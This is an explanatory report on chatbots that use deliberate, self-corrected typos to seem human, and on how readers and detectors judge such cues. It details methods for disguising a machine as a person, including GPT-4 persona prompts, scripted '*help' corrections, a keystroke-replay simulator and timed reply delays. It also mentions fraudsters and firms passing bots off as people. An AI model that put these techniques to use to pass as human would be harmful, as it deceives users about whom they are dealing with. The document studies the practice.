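# Deliberate typos and self-correction in chatbots that pass as human, and how detectors respond

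## What a deliberate typo is and how a chatbot displays one

A deliberate typo is a typing mistake that a chatbot's makers put into its messages on purpose, usually to make users think the chatbot is human. Suppose a customer opens a chat window on a phone company's website, and an agent called Maya writes, "Hi, how can I helo you today?" A moment later Maya sends "*help", using the asterisk that people put in text messages to mark a correction. Maya is a program, and both messages were scripted in advance.

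Maya is invented, but the typo comes from a real study. *Imperfectly Human* (Bluvstein, Zhao and Barasch, 2024) tested whether people would think a simple scripted chatbot was more human if its greeting included "helo" and "*help". Most chatbots now run on large language models, programs that have learned from huge amounts of text to produce more of it. These spell almost perfectly and answer almost at once. Zhou and Hu (2024), in *Beyond Words*, suggest that this speed and precision could reveal that a chatbot is a machine. A designer who wants to hide this therefore has to fake both the mistakes and the time that typing takes.

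### Slips of the finger and errors of knowledge

In this report, a typo is an error in typing a word the writer knows how to spell, such as "esle" for "else". A misspelling such as "definately" doesn't count, because the writer may not know the correct spelling and will probably repeat the error. Conijn, Van Zaanen and colleagues (2019), in *How to Typo?*, take their definition from the writing researcher Wengelin, for whom typos are "slips of the keyboard", made despite knowing the spelling.

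It can be hard for an observer to tell which kind of mistake a writer has made. Conijn and colleagues list several rules of thumb that researchers use to label errors in keystroke recordings. A mistake is probably a slip if the writer spelled the same word correctly earlier, if the wrong letter sits next to the right one on the keyboard, or if the result is hardly pronounceable ("improant" for "important"). If researchers are still in doubt, they count the mistake as a slip when the writer repaired it within a second of the previous keystroke. A person reading a chat can use the spelling clues but normally can't see the timing.

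Typing errors follow patterns, so they can be imitated. MacNeilage sorted them into classes in 1964 while studying how people put language in order. Bührke, Brendel and colleagues (2021), in *Is Making Mistakes Human?*, used those classes to write believable mistakes for a chatbot. In a neighbouring-key error, the typist hits the key beside the intended one, such as "e" for "r". The typist can also swap two letters ("ht" for "th"), drop one ("lenth" for "length") or double the wrong one ("eroors" for "errors"). "Helo" for "help" is therefore a neighbouring-key error, and "esle" for "else" is a swap.

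Some of these classes are much more common than others. Grudin (1983), in *Error Patterns in Novice and Skilled Transcription Typing*, re-examined 60,000 cases, published in 1928, in which a typist had struck one letter in place of another. In 43% the wrong key was the immediate neighbour in the same row, and in another 15% it was a neighbour in the same column. About 10% were mirror-image errors, in which the typist used the corresponding finger of the wrong hand. In Grudin's own recordings, swapped letters made up 3% to 11% of the errors of six professional typists and 4% of those of beginners. The professionals' most frequent mistake was an extra letter, mostly from one finger catching two keys. So "helo" is a more typical slip than "esle", at least for people copying text on a full-sized keyboard. Errors may well differ when people type with their thumbs on a phone.

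When typists hit a neighbouring key that belongs to a different finger, they have usually used the wrong finger rather than aimed badly. Grudin filmed typists' hands and found that the finger that normally serves the wrong key had struck it in 22 of 25 such errors by skilled typists and 42 of 44 by novices. A chatbot has no fingers, and Bluvstein and colleagues suspect that "helo" appeals partly because the mistake implies a body.

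### Left standing, repaired in a second message, or retyped in view

A program can put the same slip before a reader in three ways, and they ask quite different things of the software.

The easiest way to display a deliberate typo is to send the message with the typo in it and leave it uncorrected. Bührke and colleagues did this with a chatbot that took bookings for rental e-bikes. A designer can write the errors into a script or have a language model produce them by giving it a persona prompt, which is written instructions about what character and style to adopt. In *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test*, Jones and Bergen (2024) gave OpenAI's GPT-4 a prompt describing a young person who keeps messages very short, uses slang, does not take the conversation very seriously and makes occasional spelling errors. Asking for errors this way takes one line of instruction,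 but it leaves the choice of errors to the model. Unless the prompt also describes how people mistype, the output may contain misspellings that look more like poor spelling than hurried typing.

Sending the correction in a second message, like Maya's "*help", takes slightly more work because the program has to send two messages in a row and keep track of the error. The correction can also be misread if the first message already seems complete. A University of Colorado Boulder (2020) analysis of text messaging describes a writer who sent "Um yup" and then "Okay", meaning the second as a correction of the first. The other person took the first message as complete, read "Okay" as a reply to it, and asked, "Am I dumb or ???" A correction that arrived before the writer's turn was over caused no such confusion. Using an asterisk and sending the correction immediately both help. Some chat interfaces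 leave little room for a separate correction. In Jones and Bergen's experiment, each participant could send only one message at a time.

Finally, the reader can watch the repair as it happens. The letters "helo" appear one by one, the cursor backs up over the "o", and a "p" takes its place. This is much closer to how people type. Citing earlier research, Conijn and colleagues report that writers usually fix typos almost at once and rarely leave them in the finished text. They also cite an analysis by the writing-software company Grammarly that counted 13.8 errors per 100 words in the morning and 17 in the evening, far more than most people would guess from their friends' messages. But ordinary messaging apps show at most a sign that the other person is typing, and then the finished message, so a visible backspace is rather unlike anything most people have seen in a chat window.

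### How a typing simulator works

Zhou and Hu built and published a program that produces such visible repairs. The language model writes a clean reply, and separate software then makes up a sequence of typos and corrections that leads to that reply and plays it on the screen.

When the user sends a message, the program passes it to the language model, a version of GPT-3.5 in the experiment, with an added line that limits the number of sentences and words. Without such a limit, the model tended to write answers too long for casual chat. The program receives the complete reply before the user sees any of it.

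The program then plans the edits by picking sentences, words or characters at random, at rates the operator has set, and marking each for deletion, insertion or modification. For a word change, it looks up a synonym in an online dictionary service to display first and later replace with the model's own word. For a deletion, it adds an unnecessary word from a stock of common chat vocabulary, to be removed later. It edits each item at most once, and it exempts the opening of a sentence from some edits because people seldom go back and change it. At the end of this stage, the program has a starting text, a list of actions and the final text.

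The last step is to play the typing back to the user. If the model has returned "I usually play tennis on Sundays", the user might see "I often", then a pause, then "often" being deleted and replaced with "usually". A little later, "tenmis" might appear and change to "tennis". The operator can set the time per typed character, the pause before each word, the speed of deletion and the speed at which the cursor moves through the text. The program draws the actual waiting times from a normal distribution around those settings, so the time between keystrokes varies. Some edits happen mid-sentence and others only after the whole paragraph is on the screen.

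The design covers four levels of text. The program can fix a typo at the character level, swap one term for another at the word level, add a clarifying sentence at the sentence level, and hesitate before finishing a block of text at the paragraph level. Most of these behaviors don't involve typos. A person who replaces "often" with "usually" is having a second thought rather than correcting a mistake, and Zhou and Hu wanted that effect too, to convey uncertainty.

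The simulator is weakest at faking wrong words. A wrong word has to be one that the speaker might have been about to say, and Zhou and Hu concede that their random choices could look unnatural or have nothing to do with the sentence. Wrong letters are easy to fake because keyboards have a fixed layout and the types of typo are well known. Zhou and Hu tested the simulator only in a small pilot study, which had usable data from 11 people and found no statistically significant differences between versions.

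The deception began before the chat, when participants waited 5 to 15 seconds to be connected to their "partner", since a partner who is available instantly at any hour seems like a machine. The researchers did not tell participants beforehand whether the partner was a person or a program.

### How long to wait before answering

Many systems skip the moving cursor and only hold the finished message back for a plausible time. Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, did this for every machine in their experiments, with a delay that grew with the length of the reply and of the message before it. Their formula, in seconds, is roughly:

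delay = 1 + 0.3 × (characters in the reply) + 0.03 × (characters in the message it answers) + a random thinking time

For a 30-character reply to a 40-character message, the delay includes a fixed 1 second, 9 seconds for typing and 1.2 seconds for reading. It also includes a thinking time drawn from a gamma distribution, which produces mostly short waits and a few long ones. The distribution's two parameters are 2.5 and 0.25. If 0.25 is the scale, the average thinking time is their product, about 0.6 seconds, and the whole delay is about 11.8 seconds. If 0.25 is a rate, as some textbooks define the second parameter, the average is 2.5 divided by 0.25, or 10 seconds, and the whole delay is about 21 seconds.

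The constants are sensible. At 0.3 seconds per character and five characters per word, the simulated typing speed is 40 words a minute, between Grudin's beginners at about 20 and the professionals at 61 to 90. The simulated reading speed is 400 words a minute, which is fast. Typing accounts for most of the delay, so long replies are very slow. A message at the interface's 300-character limit would take 90 seconds to type in a five-minute conversation. Short messages therefore suit the time limit as well as the persona.

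Readers notice such delays, but can take them as a sign of either a human or a machine. In Jones and Bergen's 2024 experiment, one person was completely confident that GPT-4 was human because it "Took a while ti Google Addis ababa" (the "ti" is the person's own typo, made by hitting a neighbouring key). Another was equally confident that a real human was a machine, partly because the answers took so long.

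### The imitation test, and who wants to pass it

The people making these judgements were taking part in a Turing test, an imitation test that the mathematician Alan Turing proposed in 1950. In Turing's three-party version, an interrogator exchanges text messages with two witnesses, one human and one machine. Both present themselves as human, and the interrogator has to say which one is. Jones and Bergen ran this version on a split screen with a five-minute limit, and later repeated it with a fifteen-minute limit. The interrogator chose a witness, stated a level of confidence and gave a reason.

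The two-party test is simpler to run. The interrogator talks to one witness and decides whether it is a person or a program. *Who are you?* (2026) describes a version with more than 1.5 million players and two-minute chats. *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (2026) used a group version, which put several people and several AI systems into the same conversation.

Jones and Bergen expect the three-party test to be harder for the machine because the interrogator can compare it directly with a real person, rather than only with a mental picture of how people write, as in the two-party test. The interrogator also knows that exactly one witness is human, and so can't call every witness human or every witness a machine. Every win for the machine in a three-party test is a loss for a person, so a machine that wins half the time is indistinguishable from the people it faced. A two-party score of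 50% doesn't show this, because interrogators might accept real humans more often than that. A staged typo such as "helo" only has to match what the interrogator expects of a person in a two-party chat, but in a three-party test the interrogator can also compare it with a real person's typing.

Contest entrants were early users of deliberate typos. Bluvstein and colleagues note that some programmers added them to make their entries seem human in the Loebner Prize, an annual imitation test that ran from 1990 to 2020. Companies have a commercial motive because chatbots are cheaper to run at scale, but customers may prefer human agents, whom they expect to understand their problems better. The same researchers warn that knowing what makes an agent seem human might tempt firms to pass off bots as people.

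A fraudster needs the false identity to deceive people. In UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, Bergen describes people who would like to use bots to get others to hand over their social security numbers, and also mentions people who want votes or have something to sell. Researchers need the disguise because they cannot measure how people treat a partner of unknown identity if they reveal the identity first. Zhou and Hu told their participants about the AI at the end of the experiment.

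## Why a corrected mistake can look like a sign of a person

A typo might hurt a chatbot, since people often take mistakes as a sign of stupid software and tend to think less of human writers who make them. But in some studies people liked someone better after a blunder. Trying to reconcile these findings, Bluvstein and colleagues noticed that the studies had presented the mistakes differently. In the studies where mistakes hurt, participants read a finished email or essay with the errors still in it. In the studies where mistakes helped, participants nearly always saw the mistake happen as part of a sequence of events, and the person who made it then corrected or at least acknowledged it. So whether a mistake counts for or against a writer might depend on what the writer does about it.

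### Paying attention and caring how one looks

Bluvstein and colleagues give two reasons why a correction could make a writer seem human. First, it shows someone monitoring the conversation. "Helo" may come from a moment's inattention, but "*help" suggests that the writer reread the message and noticed the slip. Second, a correction shows concern about how one comes across. Any customer would have understood "helo", so the agent who fixes it is probably trying not to look careless.

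Both reasons depend on what readers believe about machines. Bluvstein and colleagues cite research suggesting that people think machines have little self-awareness or intention, and an essay in which the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden argues that robots don't care about anything. A reader who thought chatbots routinely reread their messages and worried about their image would have no reason to take "*help" as a sign of a person.

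The explanation is plausible, but the experiments didn't test it directly. To measure perceived humanness, participants answered questions such as whether the agent would get a joke and whether it ever got tired, but not whether it was paying attention or minded looking careless. Still, the results mostly fit. An uncorrected typo had no effect on perceived humanness, while a corrected one raised it even when participants knew that the agent was a chatbot. Since those participants already knew what the agent was, the correction must have done something besides serving as a clue to its identity.

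If the explanation is right, other visible signs of a writer at work should have a similar effect. Bluvstein and colleagues suggest testing backspace deletions and changes of mind mid-conversation. They also suggest trying other wrong keys, to test their idea that a typo implies the writer has a body. If that idea is right, typing "[" for "p" might work better than typing "o", and typing "h" might work worse. This is a separate theory, because if readers respond only to the writer's attention and concern, it shouldn't matter which wrong key the writer hit.

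### Repair in ordinary conversation

People constantly correct themselves when they talk. Emanuel Schegloff, Gail Jefferson and Harvey Sacks described how they do it in *The Preference for Self-Correction in the Organization of Repair in Conversation* (1977), a founding paper of conversation analysis, the close study of recorded everyday talk. They used "repair" to mean the ways people deal with problems in speaking, hearing and understanding, and they distinguished the person who points out a problem from the person who fixes it. Speakers usually do both themselves, often within the same sentence, as in "We're meeting on Thurs... on Friday." A listener who notices the problem tends to wait a moment and then ask something like "On Thursday?", which gives the speaker another chance to fix it. Listeners correct the speaker outright much less often.

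Most chat apps hide whatever the writer fixes before pressing "send", so a correction in a follow-up message, such as "*help", is one of the few repairs a reader sees. It is also the kind of repair that speakers favor, in which the person who made the mistake both notices and fixes it. People are used to chatbots, by contrast, apologizing and changing their answers after a user points out an error. An unprompted correction is much better evidence that the writer was paying attention than a correction the reader had to ask for.

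Schegloff and colleagues preferred "repair" to "correction" because speakers often rework phrases that had nothing wrong with them and let many real errors pass. A chatbot that fixes every slip and never revises anything else therefore imitates a person rather poorly. Zhou and Hu's typing simulator, which also replaced correct words with other correct words, came closer. But the 1977 paper is about what speakers do, so it doesn't show whether listeners take a repair as proof of a mind. Listeners had no reason to wonder about that when every speaker was human.

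### When a blunder makes someone more likeable

Psychologists call the benefit of a small blunder the pratfall effect. Elliot Aronson, Ben Willerman and Joanne Floyd demonstrated it in *The effect of a pratfall on increasing interpersonal attractiveness* (1966). They played students a tape of someone supposedly trying out for a quiz team. Depending on the tape, he answered either 92% or 30% of the difficult questions correctly, and on half of the tapes he then spilled coffee over himself. The spill made the excellent candidate more attractive to listeners and the mediocre one less so.

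The effect depends on competence, and it also seems to depend on who is judging. Robert Helmreich, Aronson and James LeFan (1970) found that a blunder improved a competent person's standing with people of average self-esteem, but not with people of high or low self-esteem. It probably also helped that spilling coffee, unlike giving a wrong answer, has nothing to do with how well someone answers quiz questions.

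The pratfall effect is a weak explanation of why "helo" in a greeting can make a chatbot seem human. The quiz candidate had shown how good he was before he spilled his coffee, whereas a chatbot that mistypes its first sentence has not yet shown any ability. Aronson and colleagues also measured how much listeners liked the candidate, and every listener already knew he was human. A reader can find a clumsy chatbot endearing without taking it for a person, or dislike a rude agent while being sure it is human.

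The analogy holds up better for the type of error. Bluvstein and colleagues think readers may forgive typos because everyone makes them and they are weak evidence of general competence. They leave open whether grammatical errors or wrong information would do more harm, and whether the answer changes when a customer wants scientific facts rather than therapy.

### Rules of thumb about machine writing

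Readers who can't see who is writing rely on ideas about how people and machines write, and these ideas are often wrong. In *Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed*, Maurice Jakesch, Jeffrey Hancock and Mor Naaman (2023) asked 4,600 people whether a person or a language model had written short self-descriptions like those on professional, dating and home-rental sites. Participants did little better than chance. They tended to treat first-person pronouns, contractions and family topics as signs of a human author, although these were poor guides. When the researchers used participants' rules of thumb to produce AI text, participants judged it human more often than text that people had written.

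In *How long before run-on sentences are preferred to em-dashes?*, Belshaw quotes the writer Max Read, who says most people can more or less see a difference between AI and human text but can't say which is which, and so attribute the text to the wrong author.

The rule that people make typos and machines don't has been fairly reliable for most chatbots. Talk of family was a bad clue because language models wrote about families too, but they seldom mistyped a word unless someone asked them to. The rule can fail when a chatbot has been told to make typos.

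### How much a corrected typo should count

Bayes' rule gives the exact strength of the clue. It combines how likely the reader thought a human was beforehand with how often humans and bots each produce the thing the reader saw:

P(human | corrected typo) = P(typo | human) × P(human) ÷ [P(typo | human) × P(human) + P(typo | bot) × P(bot)]

As an example with invented rates, suppose that half of all chat partners are human, that 20% of humans correct a typo during a chat, and that 1% of bots do. Of 1,000 chats, 500 are with humans, and 100 of those contain a corrected typo. The other 500 are with bots, and 5 of those contain one. In total, 105 chats contain a corrected typo, and 100 of them are with humans. Seeing a corrected typo therefore raises the probability that the partner is human from 50% to about 95%.

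Only the ratio between the two rates matters here, and it is 20 to 1. Rates of 2% and 0.1% would give the same answer, so a clue can be strong even if few people supply it. The lack of a corrected typo is only weak evidence of a bot, because most people don't visibly correct anything in a short chat. Of the 895 chats without one, 400 are with humans, so the probability of a human falls only to 45%.

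The clue loses its value as bots copy it:

| Invented share of bots that correct a typo | Probability of a human after a corrected typo | Probability of a human after none |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | 45% |
| 20%, the same as humans | 50% | 50% |
| 30% | 40% | 53% |

A corrected typo doesn't help a reader tell bots from people if both send one in 20% of chats, but it becomes evidence of a bot if the bots' rate rises to 30%. Scripted chatbots can easily overdo the imitation because they repeat their scripts. If every bot sent "helo" and "*help" in every chat, and the partner was equally likely to be a bot or a person, seeing the pair would leave a 17% chance that the partner was human.

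The first bots to copy the human habit of correcting typos meet readers who still have good reason to take it as a sign of a person. If one bot in ten adopts the human rate of 20% and the rest stay at 1%, there is still an 87% chance that a corrected typo came from a human. If half of the bots adopt it, the chance is about 66%.

Readers may go on trusting a corrected typo as a sign of a person for too long. A customer who sees one chat can't measure how often bots correct typos and has to rely on past experience. A customer who still assumes the old rate of 1% will be 95% sure of talking to a person when the correct figure is 50%, even though the correction no longer helps distinguish people from bots.

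The probability that the partner is human also depends on the starting odds. If only one partner in ten is human, as might be true of a company's support chat, the original rates of 20% and 1% give a probability of about 69% rather than 95%. Jones and Bergen's three-party test starts from even odds by design.

This reasoning may also help explain why an uncorrected typo did so little to make Bluvstein and colleagues' chatbot seem human. A careless programmer can easily leave a typo in a script, so readers may have met many bots with bad spelling, but a script rarely includes a correction by accident.

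### Why it matters that typos are free to copy

Some signals stay reliable even when people have every reason to fake them. Michael Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973) explains how, using university degrees as the example. Suppose that a degree teaches nothing useful but is much easier for able people to get. Employers can then learn something about applicants from the degree, because the less able ones won't find it worth the trouble. This works only if the degree is harder for one group to get than for the other.

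A corrected typo fails this test. A person can make and fix one in a second or two, and the maker of a scripted bot can add one to every later conversation with a single extra line. Typos were good evidence for a while only because few people had programmed bots to make them. Meeting in person is a much better signal of being human, since a chatbot can't do it, but it is impractical for something like a question about a phone bill.

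In *Contrariwise*, a September column for The Saturday Evening Post, Hollandbeck (2026) applies much the same argument to articles and essays. Anyone using a language model can ask for occasional misspellings, he​​​​‌ or she notes, and models can make such mistakes unprompted because they learned from imperfect human writing. The column adds that fraudsters have long put small errors into phishing emails to make them look authentic, but offers no data on whether this works. The argument that a typo proves nothing requires only that typos be easy to copy, so it doesn't depend on the phishing example.

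Other cues have already faded without any deliberate attempt to imitate people. In WHYY's *How not to be mistaken for a chatbot*, the researcher Reinhart reports that some of the patterns he identified in earlier versions of ChatGPT have shrunk or disappeared in newer ones. Developers may remove a pattern just because readers find it annoying.

### People who leave typos in to prove they wrote something

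Some people now add typos to their writing for the same reason chatbot makers do, to convince readers that a person wrote it. *The Typo Vibe Shift*, a May 2026 article in The Atlantic, describes job applicants who deliberately add typos to their cover letters to show that they wrote them, and celebrities and chief executives whose error-ridden messages are praised for sounding authentic. These anecdotes show that some people believe the tactic works, but not how often it does or whether the applicants got interviews.

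The article also mentions a 2024 study, evidently the one by Bluvstein and colleagues, in which people viewed customer-service chatbots more warmly after the chatbots corrected an error. This finding doesn't apply well to cover letters, because an applicant who leaves "experiecne" in a letter hasn't corrected anything, and in the chat experiment an uncorrected typo did not make the chatbot seem more human.

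The article's history of printing is a better match for self-correction in chat. From about the 1500s, authors and editors added lists of errors to books that had already been printed, and some authors used them to complain that the printer was drunk or useless. Such a list could make a book more credible because it showed that somebody had checked the text. A correction such as "*help" has roughly the same effect in a chat message. Typewriters later made it easier to blame typos on the writer's laziness.

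Nicole Ellison, who studies online communication at the University of Michigan, found that readers of dating profiles took spelling mistakes as a sign that the writer was uneducated or didn't care. Hindi (2026) reports in *Does a typo prove you're human?* that Ellison now thinks a typo "maybe signals that you actually do care", since it suggests that you took the time to write the text yourself.

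Ellison made that remark to Time, the university reported it in February, and The Atlantic quoted it in May. Hindi (2026), in *In an age of AI, do typos signal authenticity?*, then announced that The Atlantic had quoted it. Around the same time, Vermes, in *People Are Loading Their Writing With Typos to Prove They’re Not AI*, retold The Atlantic's argument for readers of Futurism. Someone searching the subject could easily mistake the results for a growing body of evidence, when several of them go back to this single comment. The comment is informed, but it is a judgement about how norms are changing, whereas Ellison's earlier view came from research. Ellison also says that there are no established norms yet about using AI to write.

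Reports from autumn 2026 are more specific about motives. NPR's *Your writing was flagged as AI. What does that actually mean?* (2026) describes Sally McGraw, a ghostwriter with more than 20 years' experience. A prospective client told McGraw that several detection programs had flagged a writing sample as machine-made, though McGraw had written all of it. McGraw now avoids certain words and sentence constructions and sometimes leaves out commas, hoping that the inconsistency will look human. The client told NPR that the decision was based on experience and fit, so it is disputed whether the flags harmed McGraw. Pal (2026), in *Writers are now deliberately making mistakes*, reported on the same day in October that detectors were making writers rethink their vocabulary and punctuation.

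McGraw's missing commas aren't typos, and neither are many of the other examples. The University of Michigan illustrated Ellison's February comment with a thank-you note that included "greatful", a spelling error many people would make again. People who want to look human seem to use whatever kind of error occurs to them.

People who do use AI have adopted the same tactic. To Vima's *Writers Are Going to Extremes to Prove They Didn't Use AI*, a syndicated Wall Street Journal article, quotes Garrett Marcy, a financial account coordinator who writes with AI's help, edits the result and will leave in an accidental typo. In the same article, Andy O'Bryan, who co-founded an online group for entrepreneurs interested in AI, describes seeing more posts with a mistake in the middle of a perfect paragraph. O'Bryan's reaction is "try harder". This is an example of the 30% row of the table, because a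 lone typo in otherwise flawless prose made an experienced reader more suspicious.

According to a Use.AI survey covered in TechRadar's *Study finds people are starting to fear sounding like AI*, many workers edit AI output to make it sound more human, for instance by shortening sentences and adding small imperfections. These imperfections can lead readers to think a person wrote the text. About 35% of respondents would think less of a colleague, creator or classmate who used AI without full disclosure, which gives people a reason to hide it. However, the survey doesn't measure typos very well.

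*How developers react to AI-scented blog posts* (2026) reports that 98% of readers prefer imperfect but authentic human writing. Few people would probably say they preferred the alternative. The figure also doesn't separate authenticity from imperfection, and readers may want the first and only tolerate the second. Read, in a passage Belshaw quotes, describes tests in which people consistently preferred whichever text was labelled as human, even when AI had written it. This suggests that readers care a lot about who they think wrote a text, and that a typo would please them only to the extent that it convinced them the author was human.

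If enough people add typos, those who type accurately will look more like bots, even though they haven't changed how they write. In the invented example, suppose the share of humans who correct a typo doubles to 40% while bots stay at 1%. The chance that a chat without a correction comes from a human then falls from 45% to 38%.

### What typos cost human writers

There is better evidence that adding typos to prove authorship is risky. In *If You’re House Is Still Available, Send Me an Email*, Boland and Queen (2016) asked 83 native English speakers to imagine they were students looking for a housemate and read 12 short emails from candidates. Some emails had no errors, while others had two to four typos, such as "abuot" and "mkae", or two to four grammar mistakes, such as "your" for "you're". Different participants saw the same email with and without errors, so the content couldn't explain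 the difference in their responses.

Participants then rated the writer on ten statements, including whether he or she seemed friendly, conscientious, trustworthy and less intelligent than most of the participants' friends. Typos and grammar mistakes both lowered the ratings. Readers' age, education, time spent reading for pleasure and use of electronic communication made no difference to how much the ratings fell, but their personalities did, in different ways for typos and grammar mistakes. The effect of a deliberate typo therefore depends partly on the reader's personality.

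The ten ratings were so closely correlated that Boland and Queen combined them into a single score. Their study shows that typos made readers think less of the writer in general, but not whether intelligence or friendliness suffered more. They had earlier found that typos mainly hurt what they call academic judgements, while grammar mistakes also hurt social judgements. They suggest that readers attribute "teh" to hurry or clumsiness, but may see "to" written for "too" as ignorance.

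The number of errors probably matters as well. Boland and Queen cite research by Kreiner and colleagues in which readers judged a writer's ability less harshly for typos like "cetnered" than for misspellings like "sentered". This difference appeared when a 210-word essay contained 12 errors, but not when it contained fewer. Boland and Queen's own emails were 50 to 90 words long in the earlier study, so two to four errors made them fairly sloppy. One typo in a long letter may hurt readers' opinion of the writer much less.

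Dating profiles show a similar penalty. Tess van der Zanden and colleagues (2020), in *Impression formation on online dating sites*, found that language errors could make a profile's owner less attractive to readers who noticed them. Owners seemed less attentive when they made mechanical slips and less intelligent when they broke language rules. A dater who leaves in a typo to signal care may therefore seem careless.

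Writing errors affect hiring decisions as well as ratings. MIT News describes a study in which job applicants who used AI to improve the spelling and grammar of their résumés were 8% more likely to be hired. The software could improve several things at once, so the 8% doesn't measure the effect of a single typo. Still, it is a measured outcome, while applicants who add typos to their cover letters are only hoping that employers now see errors differently.

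Most people seem to expect typos to do harm. In a pilot survey by Bluvstein and colleagues, only 18% of participants could think of a situation where typos might be beneficial. The survey predates the press reports of 2026, and opinion may have changed since.

A typo is a poor signal of a human writer because it is easy to fake, and it is even worse because an honest person risks more by adding one than a spammer does. In Spence's example, the people with the desirable quality could send the signal more easily than the others, but the reverse is true of typos. A job applicant who adds one risks looking careless to an employer who will remember it, while a spammer whose program adds one to thousands of messages has no reputation to lose.

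The studies of emails and dating profiles were done before AI-written text became common, so their readers had little reason to find a typo reassuring. Ellison may be right that this has changed. A repeat of Boland and Queen's experiment could test this by telling half of the readers that many of the candidates had used a chatbot to write their emails. If typos now signal care, those readers should penalize them less, and perhaps even prefer emails that contain them.

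## Experiments that compare chats with and without typos

Boland and Queen asked people to judge human writers, but other researchers have put typos into a chatbot's messages, with conflicting results. Two teams found that typos made the chatbot seem less human. Bluvstein and colleagues found that typos made it seem more human, as long as the chatbot corrected them. The teams also used different tasks, questionnaires and kinds of error, and some of those differences may matter as much as the correction.

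### Typos that made a chatbot seem less human

Westerman, Cross and Lindmark (2018), in *I Believe in a Thing Called Bot*, had participants ask a prepared set of questions to a "chatbot" that a researcher was running. They varied whether the replies contained typos and whether they contained capitalized words. Typos made the respondent seem less human and, according to Bluvstein and colleagues, less intelligent and less socially attractive. Zhou and Hu suspect that prepared questions encourage participants to make assumptions about who is answering. Someone who already assumes it is a machine may well attribute a typo to bad programming.

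Bührke and colleagues expected typos to make their e-bike chatbot seem more human, but found that typos made it seem less human. They randomly assigned 228 participants to one of four versions, which all understood the same phrases. Two versions were terse ("Enter the date:"). The other two introduced themselves as Laura, used emoticons and full sentences, and took longer to send longer replies. In each pair, one version made typos and left them uncorrected. The chats were in German, and most participants were young adults recruited through social media and the researchers' personal contacts.

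Typos lowered Laura's score for perceived humanness from 6.50 to 5.76 and the plain version's from 4.33 to 3.85, though the second drop could be due to chance. These scores are weighted sums of several answers, not ratings out of 7. Typos also weakened the feeling of human contact with Laura, from 3.76 to 3.13. Ratings of the service fell slightly for both versions, but this could also be due to chance. The name, emoticons and friendlier sentences had about three times as much effect as the typos, and Laura with typos still seemed far more human than the plain version without them.

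Laura's greeting stated that it was not a human being, so participants didn't need to look for clues to its identity. Those who commented on the typos directed their comments at the developers. One called typing errors "a sign of unprofessionalism", and another thought the chatbot was "not ready for society" until the developer had fixed them. Bührke and colleagues concluded that people see a typo as the development team's failure rather than as humanlike behavior by the chatbot.

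The drop in humanness is hard to interpret because the questionnaire covered not only whether the chatbot seemed humanlike, but also whether it seemed competent, conscientious and committed to the user's questions. A human booking clerk who made typos would probably also be rated less conscientious. Bührke and colleagues reported only the combined score, so some of the drop may reflect a lower opinion of Laura's work rather than a stronger impression that Laura was a machine.

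Not all the typos were convincing slips, either. The published examples include "Leibzig" for "Leipzig", which the researchers classed as hitting a key above or below the right one. But "b" and "p" are far apart on a keyboard and sound alike, so the error looks more like not knowing how to spell the name of a large German city. Errors were also frequent. In the examples, the greeting and the questions about the date and the city each contain at least one.

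### What happens when the chatbot corrects the typo

Bluvstein and colleagues scripted their own chatbot, Angela, to control exactly which errors people saw. In Study 1A, 385 people chatted with Angela for what they believed was a project on well-being during COVID-19. The researchers called Angela a "research agent" and didn't say whether it was a person. Angela asked questions such as what the participant's big goal in life was. For half the participants, it typed "helo" for "help" and "talking" for "taking", and corrected both.

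The program also used a simple typing simulation. It paused as if reading, showed a notice that Angela was typing, and then waited as long as a person would need to type the reply at about seven characters a second. That is 84 words a minute, near the top of the range for Grudin's professional typists.

Corrected typos raised Angela's perceived humanness from 3.27 to 3.99 on a scale from 1 to 7. The midpoint is 4, so the average participant went from leaning towards a bot to being undecided.

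In Study 1B, six trained research assistants replaced the program. They followed a script and made either no typos or the same two corrected ones. The researchers told participants that the agent might be a human or a chatbot. Among the 190 participants whose data they analysed, the assistants scored 4.31 with typos and 3.58 without them, which is below both the midpoint and the program's 3.99 with corrected typos. The two experiments used different participants and questions, so their scores aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that people can tell little from a scripted chat about who is on the other end.

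Study 2 tested whether the correction was necessary. Angela made the same two typos and either corrected them or continued without acknowledging them, while a third group saw no typos.

| Study 2 | Perceived humanness (1 to 7) |
|---|---|
| No typos | 3.45 |
| Uncorrected typos | 3.50 |
| Corrected typos | 4.07 |

Uncorrected typos made practically no difference to the score. Correcting the typos raised it by about 0.6 points compared with either leaving them uncorrected or having none.

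These figures come from 518 of the 603 participants. The researchers excluded 28 people for careless or unintelligible answers, 6 for technical errors, and 51 because something in the chat had exposed the program. Most of the 51 had typed a question mark, which triggered an automatic request to try their best to answer the question. The researchers had planned these exclusions in advance, and they make sense in a test of typos. But they limit the result to chats in which nothing else exposed the program. Correcting a typo may do little to make a chatbot seem human if it has just given a nonsensical answer to a sensible question.

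An uncorrected typo is also easier to miss, since a correction like "*help" points out the error. When asked afterwards which typo the agent had made, 38% of those who had seen uncorrected typos got it wrong, compared with 15% of those who had seen corrected ones. Missed typos could have explained the whole difference between the effects of corrected and uncorrected typos, but Bluvstein and colleagues got the same pattern when they left out everyone who had failed the question, so the correction seems to do more than draw attention to the typo.

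It is less clear which part of the correction matters. An agent that sends "*help" also sends an extra message, and sending two short messages in a row is fairly typical of people texting. None of the experiments included an agent that sent a short extra message without correcting anything.

A correction doesn't need an asterisk to make an agent seem more human. In a supplementary study, 391 students answered an agent's questions, mostly by clicking buttons. The agent wrote "meat" for "meet" and "plajiarisim" for "plagiarism", then corrected them by sending "Meet you" and "Plagiarism". Perceived humanness was 2.65 with corrected errors, 2.31 with uncorrected errors and 2.25 with no errors. "Plajiarisim" looks like a spelling mistake rather than a typo, so a correction may help even when the error suggests ignorance. But the agent seemed less competent with corrected errors than with no errors,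 which didn't happen in the experiments with ordinary typos.

The students also said whether they thought the agent was a person or a chatbot. Only 4.7% said it was a person when it made no errors, compared with 10% when it left errors uncorrected and 20.3% when it corrected them. The difference between corrected and uncorrected errors could be due to chance. Even with corrections, about four in five students thought the agent was a chatbot, so a higher humanness score doesn't mean that most people take the agent for a person.

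Uncorrected errors also made no apparent difference in conversations from the Loebner Prize. Lortie and Guitton (2011), in *Judgment of the Humanness of an Interlocutor*, found that judges tended to find partners more human when they wrote more and used more sophisticated words, but not when they made spelling or grammar mistakes. The study didn't assign mistakes at random, so other differences between the partners could have hidden an effect.

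### Typos compared with names, photos and people's expectations

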